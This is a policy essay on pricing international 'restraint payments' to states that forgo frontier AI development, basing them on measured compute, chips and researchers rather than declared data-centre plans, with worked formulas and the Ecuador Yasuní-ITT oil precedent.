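# Pricing AI restraint payments from compute, chips and researchers instead of declared plans

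## Why pay for restraint, and why not rely on declared plans

A restraint payment is money or another benefit that a state receives for not developing frontier AI for a set term. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems available, which developers train in data centres with thousands of specialised chips. Restraint payments come up in debates about international agreements to slow or halt AI development. Such agreements require some states to give up something they value, and those states may refuse unless someone compensates them.

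Many of the states in question have no leading AI developer. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. If the United States and China both halted without global enforcement, they expect the next closest actor to catch up in a couple of years. If that is right, a country in third or tenth place has some bargaining power, because the leaders' restraint becomes pointless unless that country holds back too.

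### What a state gives up

A state that accepts restraint gives up the option to develop frontier AI, which has value whether or not the state would have used it. Suppose a government puts the odds that its national programme would succeed at one in five, and values success at $50 billion after costs. The option is then worth about $10 billion to that government, even though the programme would probably have failed. An outside payer can observe neither figure, while the government knows both better than anyone else and has every reason to overstate them.

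Part of what a country loses by limiting its AI development is economic growth. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that signatories would expect unrestricted AI development to raise their growth rates substantially and for a long time. Finke treats these forgone benefits as the reason most proposals include a way out. Another part of the loss is independence, since a country that builds no AI of its own has to rent it from those that do.

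How much a state loses also depends on what the agreement forbids. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, a little below what near-frontier models needed in 2025, but it lets members keep using existing AI systems on monitored chips. Under those terms, a state can still use AI in its hospitals and banks but loses the chance to train a new leading system. Paying it for the whole economic value of AI would far exceed that loss.

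A restraint payment can be based on a declared plan, which is the state's own account of what it would have built, such as an announced data centre or a national AI strategy. It can also be based on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that matters but that nobody can observe. Scher and colleagues use computing power as a proxy. They would prefer to limit AI systems by capability, but nobody can reliably predict capability before training, so they count operations in their draft instead. Restraint payments place a greater demand on the proxy, because it has to stand in for a programme that will never exist.

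The most obvious proxy is the number of accelerators in the country. An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculations, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend. These chips vary widely in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Scher and colleagues set that at 990 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format, so a chip that runs twice as fast in that format counts as two. Memory and other features also matter, though in their view less than speed. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that one site now under construction will hold about 5.1 million H100e at the end of 2028.

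The baseline is the measured level of a proxy from which the payer calculates a state's payment. A country with 40,000 H100e on the day of the count would have a baseline of 40,000, which a formula would convert into a payment.

### What existing proposals offer

Several authors have asked what might induce a state to hold back on AI or accept rules on it. They propose various inducements, most of which are not cash.

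*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) surveys the broader idea of sharing AI's gains across borders and identifies three motives for it: growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the geopolitical aims of the states that lead in AI. Benefit sharing works as a trade only under the third motive, with access to the benefits tied to compliance with safety protocols. The benefits could be access to finished AI systems, inputs such as computing power, or money from company profits and tax revenue.

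Development aid should go where need is greatest, but a restraint payment should go where the forgone option is worth most. The poorest countries have little power supply and few chips, so they have the least to sell. A scheme that tries to do both with one sum will do at least one of them badly. Dennis and colleagues also warn that sharing can spread dangerous capabilities, which is an argument against using chips as payment for restraint. Those chips would increase the capacity that the agreement is meant to limit, and if the baseline is a chip count, they would have to be left out of the next one.

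The draft by Scher and colleagues leans the other way, towards penalising states that refuse to join. Chip sales between members carry a presumption of approval. Sales to non-members carry a presumption of denial, backed by sanctions or stronger measures. Scher and colleagues describe the ability to make and own chips without a hostile response from other states as a positive incentive to join. They also offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, but give these only one sentence in a long document.

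Denial has one advantage over payment, which is that a state that exaggerates its AI ambitions attracts inspectors and export controls rather than money. But denial only works on a state that still needs chips from the coalition, and it doesn't compensate a state for giving up a programme it could have carried through. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) follows a similar logic. It proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty for nuclear weapons, with access to advanced AI chips as the main reason to take part.

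The most generous offer to third countries is in *AI 2040*, a scenario better known as Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026 as a recommendation and not a prediction. In it the United States and China agree to control the supply of AI chips and to delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a writer who contributed to the scenario, says that other countries follow the rules and in return get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of future AI-generated wealth. It also calls this a nice gesture that "isn't strictly necessary", because no other country can do much with AI.

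That remark is hard to reconcile with the concern in the MIRI draft about the next closest actor. If third countries can do little, the option they give up is worth little and a gesture is about the right price, but the same package may be far too small if one of them could reach the frontier within a few years. The promise would also fall due far in the future, when the states making it would have much less to fear from breaking it.

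None of these proposals contains a formula for what a given state should receive. Dennis and colleagues list forms of transfer without amounts. The MIRI draft has precise thresholds for chips and training runs but no schedule of payments to members. The summary of Plan A does give dollar figures for one transfer, a citizens' dividend pegged to the production of computing power, which rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. But that money goes to individuals to replace lost wages and is unrelated to what a country agreed not to build. A negotiator therefore could not take a formula for restraint payments from an existing text, and any formula, including those in the sections below, has to be constructed.

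### Announced capacity and built capacity

The simplest scheme would base payments on declared plans, and the record of data-centre announcements is the best evidence of how well that would work. Most of the figures come from private developers in the United States, who have so far had no restraint payments to seek. The figures therefore presumably show how much plans differ from what gets built even without that incentive.

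The gap between announced and built capacity is large. EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (October 2026) reports an estimate, based on thousands of planned American facilities, that about 35% of announced capacity may get built. This is a second-hand forecast, so the true share could be well above or below it. Plans with near deadlines do somewhat better. ServerNews' *В США начали строить лишь половину ЦОД* (June 2026), a Russian trade report on figures from the investment bank Jefferies, reported that construction had started on only half of the American capacity due in 2026. A month later, Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (2026) reported that as much as half of that year's capacity could be delayed.

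A restraint payment covers a set term, so the difference between a delayed project and a cancelled one matters less than it seems, though a developer might reasonably object to grouping them together. If a state signs up for five years and its flagship data centre would have slipped to year six anyway, the state gave up nothing within the term by not building it.

Requests for grid connections can count the same project several times, though they look like firmer evidence than press releases because an applicant has to name a site and a load. EconoTimes notes that requests in Texas exceed five times the state's existing electricity supply, and that some applicants are weighing several sites. If a company wants one 500 MW data centre and applies in four places to see which utility answers first, each application may be sincere, but together they show 2,000 MW of demand where there is 500.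 It is unclear how much of the Texan total comes from duplicates, but a payer who added up a country's connection requests would pay for some projects several times over.

National projects show the same gap on a larger scale. In May 2025, the UAE and US presidents unveiled a planned 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with ground broken on the first 1 GW (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). Nineteen months later, Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported the completion of two buildings for the first 200 MW, or 4% of the announced capacity. The site was only then entering commissioning, the testing before normal operation, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

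None of this makes the Emirati announcement dishonest, since campuses of this size are built in stages and 200 MW in nineteen months is not slow. But at an invented rate of $100,000 a year per megawatt, a payer would owe $500 million a year based on the declared plan and $20 million based on completed buildings. A government could easily announce 10 GW instead of 5, which would double the first sum without changing the second.

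Plans also change for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. In September 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that the Emirates were replacing the single campus with smaller, dispersed, hardened sites after Iran named the campus as a target. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described a one-gigawatt cluster inside a five-gigawatt campus. (G42 is the Emirati company that leads the project.) The two accounts may be compatible if total capacity stays the same and only the layout changes. A payer whose payments depended on the declared plan would first have to find out which plan was in force.

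### The case for counting plans

All this favours basing payments only on the compute, chips and researchers a state already has. The objection is that these can be a poor measure of what the state gives up by holding back, especially for states that have just begun to build.

Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centres worldwide and identified the AI-oriented ones. They count 13.8 GW of AI capacity in 2024 and project 48.5 GW by 2030 from publicly disclosed expansion plans. The projected growth is very uneven across countries. UK capacity grows 28-fold to 1.4 GW, which implies a starting point of around 50 MW. Over the same years, electricity use by AI data centres is projected to rise 9.7-fold in India and 8.1-fold in Malaysia, but by only 67% in the Netherlands and 58%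 in Singapore. A 2024 baseline would therefore be a tolerable guide to the Dutch programme but would miss nearly all of the British one. An early cut-off date, after which new hardware no longer raises the baseline, would make that error permanent.

Much of the new British data-centre capacity may end up running other people's models for paying customers rather than supporting a frontier AI programme. But a state with buildings, power and chips is closer to being able to start such a programme than a state without them, and it can do the remaining work quickly. Finke considers a country far behind the leaders that acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and then starts on the buildings. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest planned for a one-gigawatt site is twelve months. His example is a country outside the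 agreement, but the same construction times apply to one deciding whether to join. It could have almost no chips on the day of the count and a serious programme a year later.

Countries can also hold the option jointly. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that mid-sized economies could probably produce frontier models in the next few years by pooling the computing capacity they have, plan to build or could obtain, although keeping up with the leaders after that would take much more investment. If so, part of what each country would give up by signing is its share in a joint project, and counting the chips inside its borders won't reveal that share.

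Plans are informative, so the natural compromise is to count them at a discount. Xie and colleagues do this in their projection by multiplying each site's power by a realisation factor that depends on its stage of development, which means a planned site can count for less than its full power. This is sensible for a forecast, because the developers gain nothing from the researchers' choice of factor.

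A payment changes that by giving governments a reason to inflate their declarations. Suppose the payer takes the American estimate and credits every declared megawatt at 35%. A government that plans to build 100 MW and says so is credited with only 35, and would have to declare 286 MW to be credited with its true plan. A government that plans to build nothing can declare 1,000 MW and be credited with 350. A harsher discount only makes the next round of declarations bigger. Discounting by stage of development works better, as long as a state cannot reach a stage just by signing a document. Poured foundations and delivered transformers qualify, since they cost money and can be inspected.

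## From measured inputs to a payment

If a payer knew everything about a state's prospects, the right price for its restraint would be the chance that it would reach the frontier during the term, times what reaching it would be worth to that state. With p for the chance and V for the worth:

P = p × V

The price P is the lowest sum that leaves the state no worse off, on average, than if it had gone ahead. The state's restraint could be worth far more or far less than P to the payer.

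The closest calculation in the literature is a game-theory model that Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to study when a halt to superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. In the model, each of two superpowers either races or pauses. The chance of winning depends on a capability gap, which combines computing power, research progress and GDP. As in the calculation here, how much the winner gains over the loser is a separate variable, but they do not use the model to set a payment.

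They also include the harm to everyone if the developer loses control of the system, which P = p × V leaves out. They put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%. At that risk, a programme that reaches its goal leaves a state worse off on average if the state thinks catastrophe is more than 5.7 times as bad as a safe success is good (0.85 divided by 0.15). Such a state would hold back without payment, provided its rivals held back too. Few governments seem to hold that view, but V should be net of whatever danger the state itself sees, so a state that becomes more worried should accept less money.

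Outsiders can't observe p, so the formulas below replace it with a function of compute C (in H100e) and the number of AI researchers T (for talent), both of which outsiders can try to count.

P = V × f(C, T)

V is then set by negotiation. Using the same V for every state is simplest, and every difference between two states' payments then comes from C and T. But it implies that reaching the frontier is worth as much to Luxembourg as to India. Scaling V by GDP would fix that, but would pay rich states more for the same chips.

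### Five forms and three invented states

The following example uses three hypothetical states, with invented numbers and dollar amounts. State A has 500,000 H100e and 4,000 researchers. State B has 50,000 H100e and 1,500 researchers. State C has only 2,000 H100e and 300 researchers, but it has announced a plan to install 1 million H100e. (In formulas, C on its own always means compute.)

The simplest formula is a fixed rate per H100e. Suppose V is $50 billion and a state with 25 million H100e would be certain to succeed. If the chance of success rises linearly up to that point, each H100e adds $2,000 ($50 billion divided by 25 million). State A receives $1 billion for the term, State B $100 million and State C $4 million. A payer who uses this formula assumes that the first chip adds as much to the chance as the millionth, that researchers add nothing, and that it makes no difference whether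 one laboratory holds all 500,000 H100e or fifty banks hold 10,000 each. The total payment has no upper limit, because it grows with every chip counted.

A fixed pool caps the bill. The payer sets aside, say, $10 billion and divides it in proportion to compute, which gives State A 90.6%, State B 9.1% and State C 0.4%. This treats the frontier as a lottery with one winner, in which each chip is a ticket. Each state's payment depends on who else signs. If a fourth state joined with 500,000 H100e, State A's share would drop to 47.5%, although it would be giving up just as much as before. But each signatory also has a reason to challenge the others' counts, since an inflated claim by one reduces the others' shares. The division also ignores compute held by non-signatories. If the leading developers don't sign, the three states together may hold very few of the tickets.

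Under a threshold, programmes below a minimum size receive nothing, on the view that they have no chance of success. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a modest lead decides the race when technological uncertainty is low, but outcomes are less clear-cut when it is higher. By the same logic, a payer who knew exactly how much compute the frontier takes could defend a threshold, while one who didn't would do better with a gradual curve. With a threshold of 10,000 H100e and the $2,000 rate, States A and B receive what they did before and State C receives nothing. However, a state with 9,999 H100e would gain $20 million by adding one more. Paying only for the chips above the threshold removes that jump and lowers the payments to $980 million for State A and $80 million for State B.

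The other two forms bring in researchers. One multiplies the inputs and takes the square root:

f(C, T) ∝ √(C × T)

Doubling either input alone raises the result by 41%, and doubling both doubles it. A state with no researchers gets nothing, however many chips it has. The formula assumes that each input makes the other more productive, and that plenty of one can partly make up for a shortage of the other. State A takes 82.6% of the pool, State B 16.0% and State C 1.4%. State B gets a larger share than it would from compute alone because it has a tenth of State A's compute but more than a third of its researchers. The equal weighting is a guess. If compute has a weight of 0.8 and researchers 0.2, the shares move most of the way back to the compute-only split, to 87.9%, 11.5% and 0.6%. Units cancel out in a pool, so counting compute in some other chip's equivalents would leave every share unchanged.

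The last form pays for whichever input is scarcer:

f(C, T) ∝ min(C / k, T)

Here k is the number of H100e that one researcher can put to use. A surplus of chips or researchers can't make up for a shortage of the other. With k at 100, State A has enough compute for 5,000 researchers but only 4,000 researchers, so its score is 4,000. State B scores 500 and State C scores 20, both limited by their chips. The shares are 88.5%, 11.1% and 0.4%. But someone has to choose k, and the choice greatly affects the shares. At 20 H100e per researcher, State B's score triples to 1,500 and its share rises to 26.8%.

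| Form | State A | State B | State C | State C if its plan counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate of $2,000 per H100e | $1,000m | $100m | $4m | $2,004m |
| Same rate, threshold of 10,000 H100e | $1,000m | $100m | $0 | $2,004m |
| Pool, by compute | 90.6% | 9.1% | 0.4% | 64.6% |
| Pool, by √(C × T) | 82.6% | 16.0% | 1.4% | 24.5% |
| Pool, by scarcer input (k = 100) | 88.5% | 11.1% | 0.4% | 6.3% |

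The final column shows the payments if the payer counts the chips State C has announced. In a $10 billion pool divided by compute, State C's payment rises from $36 million to about $6.5 billion, and State A's share falls to 32.2%. Crediting only 35% of the plan, in line with the estimate for American data centres, would still give State C 39% of the pool. The forms that include researchers look much safer, because State C's 300 researchers can use only 30,000 of the promised million chips when k is 100. But if the plan also claimed 10,000 new researchers and the payer believed it, State C would take 65.6% of the pool under the square-root form and 69.0% under the scarcer-input form. Changing the function therefore can't make it safe to count declared plans.

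### Whether the inputs predict frontier ability

All five formulas depend on compute, and China is the hardest case for them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the United States' share of the AI compute supplied since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%. A fixed rate per H100e would therefore value the Chinese option at about a seventh of the American one.

The models are much closer than that. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In data up to December 2025, Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap had stayed between four and 14 months. Later estimates are similar. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the American lead at six to nine months in November 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gave nine months as the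 upper end and named export controls as one cause of the gap. On the Arena rankings, the best American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026, according to a Stanford report quoted by Futurism.

How badly this damages the formula depends on what "reaching the frontier" means. If it means having the best system in the world at a given moment, a state that is always seven months behind never gets there. Every model at the frontier since 2023 in the same Epoch data was American. Under this definition, a formula that gave the follower a seventh of the American price would be too generous. But if the frontier is a fixed level of capability, such as the level at which a system becomes dangerous, the follower reaches it seven months after the leader, and over a five-year term that delay hardly lowers its chance of getting there. An agreement meant to prevent dangerous systems should use the fixed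 level, and a price proportional to compute then undervalues a country in China's position by a wide margin.

One reason for the mismatch is that national totals add up chips that never work together. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that a fivefold American advantage in compute would give a lead of only three to six months because the lead depends on the compute in a single project. Google, probably the American company with the most compute, had about 15% of the world's advanced chips and didn't use all of them for AI. OpenAI had 5–10%, and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had barely 1%. A government that pooled its companies' chips could close much of the gap without buying any. For a payer, this means that two states with the same chip count can have very different options, depending on how easily each could concentrate its hardware.

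Another reason is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to gain some of its ability at a fraction of the cost. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says this is done by creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect a model's answers. Anthropic competes with the developers it accuses and campaigns for tighter export controls, so its view of how much distillation explains should be discounted somewhat. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts also credit the Chinese companies' own efficiency.

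The split between the two explanations matters for the price. A state keeps an ability that comes from efficiency whatever others do, but an ability that comes from distillation depends on others continuing to build better models to copy. If the American developers halted under the same agreement, a state that had relied on distillation would have less to give up than its record suggests, a difference that neither C nor T captures.

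Much the same is true of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and modify. Since January 2026, the best of them have lagged the best closed models by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. As long as that continues, even State C can obtain a system a few months behind the frontier with almost no training compute. That improves its starting position but reduces what its own programme would add.

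Some countries have the opposite problem, with many chips and few developers. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in data centres in Southeast Asia, on American chips that they could not legally import into China. Counting chips by location credits them to the host country, which may have nobody able to build a frontier model. Whoever writes the attribution rule would have to decide whether the host should get that credit. Including T in the formula at least lowers the host's payment.

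This seems to support one of the forms that combine chips and researchers, and several authors describe the inputs as complements. Anthropic calls better algorithms a multiplier of compute and not a substitute for it, which fits the product. It also writes that talent, data and algorithms are "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient", which is closer to a threshold. The model of national AI capacity in Clancy and Naugle's *AI Sovereignty* (2026) is closer to the scarcer-input form. In it, growth needs accelerators, electricity, water, data and skilled staff, and stalls when one of them runs short. A country with many accelerators may grow for a while and then lack the power or water to run them. But the model is a diagram of causes without estimated numbers, so it can't supply a value for k or show that the square root is wrong.

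There is also some evidence that researchers move to where the chips are. In Freedom Frequency, Wang writes that Chinese researchers move to American laboratories for the pay, the colleagues and the larger supply of compute. If so, the 1,500 researchers in State B may not stay long with only 50,000 H100e to share, and a one-day count would overstate what the state could do later in the term. Compute would then be the better single input, even where talent matters just as much as compute.

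### Falling compute requirements

The amount of compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and gives it a capability score of 126. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 137 with 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a sixth as many. Grok 4, from the American company xAI, took an estimated 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and scored 147. Four months later, Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 145 with less than a hundredth as many operations. Epoch labels the Grok compute figure speculative, and the error ranges of the Grok and Kimi scores overlap.

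These ratios probably exaggerate the progress, because a developer's total leaves out the compute used for failed experiments and for training any stronger model it distilled from. Even so, differences of this size make any minimum hard to defend for long. Running at 40% of their top speed, State C's 2,000 H100e could repeat the DeepSeek-V3 training run in about 50 days and GPT-4's in ten months. A threshold of 10,000 H100e would exclude State C as having no chance, although it has the hardware to train a model better than the world's best of two years earlier. It would still need people who knew how to do it, and by the end of 2025 frontier models were scoring above 150.

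Compute gives a rough ranking of countries by their ability to train frontier models. The two countries with the most compute have the strongest developers, and a country with no chips and no way to get them will not train a frontier model soon. But among the countries that could plausibly try, the number of chips is a weak guide to which would succeed.

### Why the rate has to change over time

A rate per chip goes out of date even if the payer sets it correctly on the day of signing. Counting chips in H100e adjusts for faster hardware but not for better training methods, which let the same number of H100e achieve more each year.

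The sixfold saving between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 over two years is about 2.5-fold a year, though one pair of models is thin evidence for a trend. At that pace, if 25 million H100e guaranteed success at signing, 10 million would be enough a year later and 1.6 million after three years. The payment rate that matches the forgone option would then rise from $2,000 per H100e to $5,000 after one year and $31,250 after three. Over the three years, State A's chance of success would rise from 2% to 31% without any new chips, and the value of its option from $1 billion to more than $15 billion. If the treaty still offered $1 billion, State A would have a strong reason to leave. But an H100 cost $31,250 in 2025, so if new chips still raised the baseline, the payment could cover their purchase.

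Whether the rate should rise or fall over time depends on who else has signed. The calculation above assumes a fixed target, which suits an agreement that aims at a set level of capability or one in which the leading developers have also stopped. If the leaders continue, the target rises. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and a state with a frozen stock of chips falls further behind every month. If keeping up took twice as much compute each year, even after the savings from better methods, the right rate would halve annually, from $2,000 to $1,000 to $500.

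A treaty could deal with this by naming a capability level and tying the rate to the smallest amount of compute known to reach it. But the data for such an index are getting worse. Epoch AI has no training-compute estimate for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, three of the strongest models at the end of 2025, so the index would have to rely largely on open-weight models. Many of those come from Chinese companies, whose government might be a party to the treaty.

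A pool is easier to maintain. When every H100e becomes more valuable by the same factor, the shares under the compute and square-root forms do not change, so the parties only have to renegotiate the total. Under the scarcer-input form, they would also have to revisit k.

### Ecuador's price for unextracted oil

In 2007 Ecuador tried to sell restraint at a price calculated from a measured quantity. Its president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave the oil under part of the Yasuní National Park in the Amazon in the ground indefinitely if the rest of the world paid half the income Ecuador would give up. The scheme became known as the Yasuní-ITT initiative, after the Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini oil fields.

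*Sell the oil deposits!* (Bucaram, Fernandez and Grijalva, 2016) sets out the formula behind Ecuador's request. The designers assumed production of 900 million barrels over 25 years, or 36 million a year. At a price of $32 a barrel and a production cost of $12, that makes $720 million a year. Discounting future income at 9% a year brings the total to a little over $7 billion. The official figure was $7.2 billion, and Ecuador asked for half, $3.6 billion.

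The terms gave the donors some protection. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Yasuni-ITT Initiative in Ecuador* (2013), the money was to arrive over 13 years through a trust fund at the United Nations Development Programme. Contributors of $50,000 or more received certificates that Ecuador would have to redeem if it ever drilled.

By 2013 donors had pledged $336 million but delivered only $13.3 million, which Bucaram and colleagues calculate was 0.37% of the target. The trust fund had commitments of $52.2 million and deposits of $10.2 million. Italy had committed $44 million of that and paid in less than a tenth of its share. Germany put its $47 million directly into the park instead of the fund. Correa, who said in a televised speech, "We weren't asking for charity" (PBS 2013), ended the initiative in August 2013 and opened the fields to drilling.

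Ecuadorians later tried to stop the drilling themselves. In a 2023 referendum 58.95% voted to leave the oil in the ground, and the government closed the first of 247 wells in August 2024 (Morales, *Gobierno de Ecuador cierra el primer pozo petrolero*, 2024). Two years later the Waorani, an indigenous people of the area, were still demanding the closure (La República, *Indígenas Waorani de Ecuador exigen cumplir con cierre de bloque petrolero*, 2026). In September 2026 a blown fuse interrupted production at 161 wells (Silva, *Fuse Failure Shuts 161 Ecuador Oil Wells at Referendum-Hit ITT Block*, 2026). Later that month Amazon Watch's *Three Years After Ecuador’s Historic Yasuní Vote, the Oil Still Flows* (2026) covered a Waorani protest over the delay.

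The formula's barrel count was sounder than its price per barrel, though still uncertain. Estimates were 412 million barrels for proven reserves, 846 million for probable reserves and 1,531 million for possible ones. The formula used a price of $32 a barrel, but oil traded at around $72 in 2007 and averaged $80 over the next two years. Bucaram and colleagues redid the calculation with 846 million barrels at $80, higher costs, an initial investment of $5.5 billion and a 47% share of profits for the government. They got $10.5 billion at the same discount rate. In a million simulations with varying assumptions, the income Ecuador gave up was below $3.6 billion only 0.044% of the time.

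They conclude that the initiative was bound to fail. That may be too strong, because Ecuador had asked for only half the income from the start and offered to bear the rest. A country that values its own forest can rationally accept less than the full price, just as a state that fears advanced AI can. But Ecuador's share grew with every rise in the oil price, while the amount it asked of donors stayed at $3.6 billion.

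Bucaram and colleagues propose selling or leasing the extraction rights to a coalition of countries, at a price that follows the oil market and that the parties could renegotiate each year. Copying this for AI would be difficult because the chance of building a frontier model, unlike oil, has no market price. A coalition could buy or lease a state's chips, but the state's researchers would keep what they know.

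A better index would not have fixed the shortage of donors either, who had delivered almost none of a sum that was already too low. They had reason to hesitate because Yasuní had been a protected area for decades, so they would have been paying for protection that Ecuador's own rules already promised. Paying a state for AI restraint would raise a similar objection if export controls already kept it from buying chips. Donors also had to consider that other countries might ask for payment next. In June 2011 Gudrun Kopp, a German development official, told a parliamentary commission that paying into such a fund would "set a precedent that could ultimately prove very costly", according to the Convention on Biological Diversity.

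## Counting installed accelerators

Accelerators vary in performance, unlike the barrels in which Ecuador could count its oil, so a count has to start by converting them to H100 equivalents (H100e). An analyst divides a chip's peak operations per second by the H100's peak in the same number format. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses 8-bit operations, and an H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion of these per second.

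The Siyuan 590, made by the Chinese company Cambricon, has a reported 8-bit peak of 512 trillion operations per second. Dividing that by the H100's 1,980 trillion gives 0.26, so 100,000 of these chips count as 26,000 H100e. In the 16-bit format that Scher and colleagues use, the reported peak is 345 trillion against the H100's 990 trillion, which gives 0.35 per chip and a total of 35,000 H100e. A treaty would have to fix the format in advance, or each state would argue for the one that rates its own chips highest.

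The same division gives these values for chips whose specifications Epoch AI has collected:

| Chip | Designer | Peak 8-bit operations (trillion per second) | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Nvidia | 1,980 | 1 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 1,500–1,600 | 0.76–0.81 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 560–800 | 0.28–0.40 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 624 | 0.32 |
| Siyuan 590 | Cambricon | 512 | 0.26 |

The range for the Ascend 910B is wide because Huawei makes several versions. Epoch AI's best estimates for 2024 and 2025 total 600,000 chips. Rating every chip at the top of the range instead of the bottom would add about 73,000 H100e, or $146 million at the invented rate of $2,000 per H100e. The peak figure usually comes from the manufacturer, which may be a company in the state asking for payment. Inspectors would do better to time a standard program on a sample of chips than to trust the data sheet.

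Peak speed is also only part of what makes a chip useful. The H200 has 141 GB of memory and the H100 has 80 GB, but each counts as one unit because their peak speeds are similar. The figure also leaves out software and networking, the cables and switches that let thousands of chips work on one model. If developers could get 40% of peak speed out of one state's chips but only 20% out of another's because the programming tools were worse, the first state would have twice the usable computing power for the same H100e.

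Reliability may matter less, at least for Nvidia's chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where operators replaced about 0.45% of the chips a year. Less proven chips may fail more often. A negotiator could add a correction for each of these features, but each correction would give the parties another number to dispute.

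Even the crude conversion is much better than counting chips. The Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2, built in 2013, had 48,000 AI chips, while Summit in the United States had 27,648. Yet in January 2019 Summit led the world in AI computing power and Tianhe-2 wasn't in the top ten (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*). The same reversal can happen between states. If one state has 100,000 Siyuan 590s and another has 40,000 H100s, the first would get 71% of a pool divided by number of chips but only 39% if it were divided by H100e.

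### What the public data can show

Most chip designers don't publish how many accelerators they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. For Nvidia, it splits each quarter's revenue from AI computing hardware among chip models, using the company's remarks to investors, and divides each part by an estimated average price.

Estimating the number of chips from revenue depends heavily on the assumed price. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia earned about $126 billion from the H100 and H200 outside China up to October 2025. That implies about 5 million chips at $25,000 each, or 4.2 million at $30,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the number at 4 million, along with 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, somewhat above Huang's figure for the older chips and about 15% below his figure for Blackwell.

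That is good accuracy for an outside estimate, but Nvidia discloses more than its competitors do. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, and Amazon then disclosed 1.4 million. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 production range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis), though the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Even so, a payer setting a Chinese baseline would have to rely mostly on what Huawei or the Chinese government reported.

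Even an accurate sales figure also doesn't show where the chips are or whether anyone has installed them. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, because the paperwork for chips smuggled into China would name some other country. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) quotes an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

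Pilz and colleagues instead searched company announcements, existing lists and other public sources for AI supercomputers, and recorded the location, owner and chips of about 500 systems. This is closer to what a payer needs, but they estimate that the dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in March 2025.

Multiplying each country's total by five or ten to make up for the gap could overstate the capacity of small states. Pilz and colleagues consider the overall distribution broadly representative, which may hold for the American share of 75% and the Chinese share of 15% but is much less likely to hold for a small state. A government that has publicised its one national supercomputer may already have all its capacity in the dataset, and in that case multiplying by five would credit it with five times what it has.

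Small states can also drop out of the data altogether. To qualify, a system must have at least 1% of the leading system's computing power when it starts up. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and H200s, so the minimum was around 2,000 H100e. The imaginary State C, with exactly that amount, would qualify if it kept all its chips in one place, but not if it split them between two.

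The Top500, a long-running list of the world's fastest supercomputers, has a simpler weakness in that operators choose whether to submit their machines. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) uses it to compare countries by number of systems and operations per second. That is reasonable for a study of scientific publishing, but companies training commercial models have little reason to submit theirs. A restraint payment would give them a reason, and submissions would suddenly increase. Older entries would then be more useful, since nobody submitted them with a payment in mind.

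### Declarations, registries and inspections

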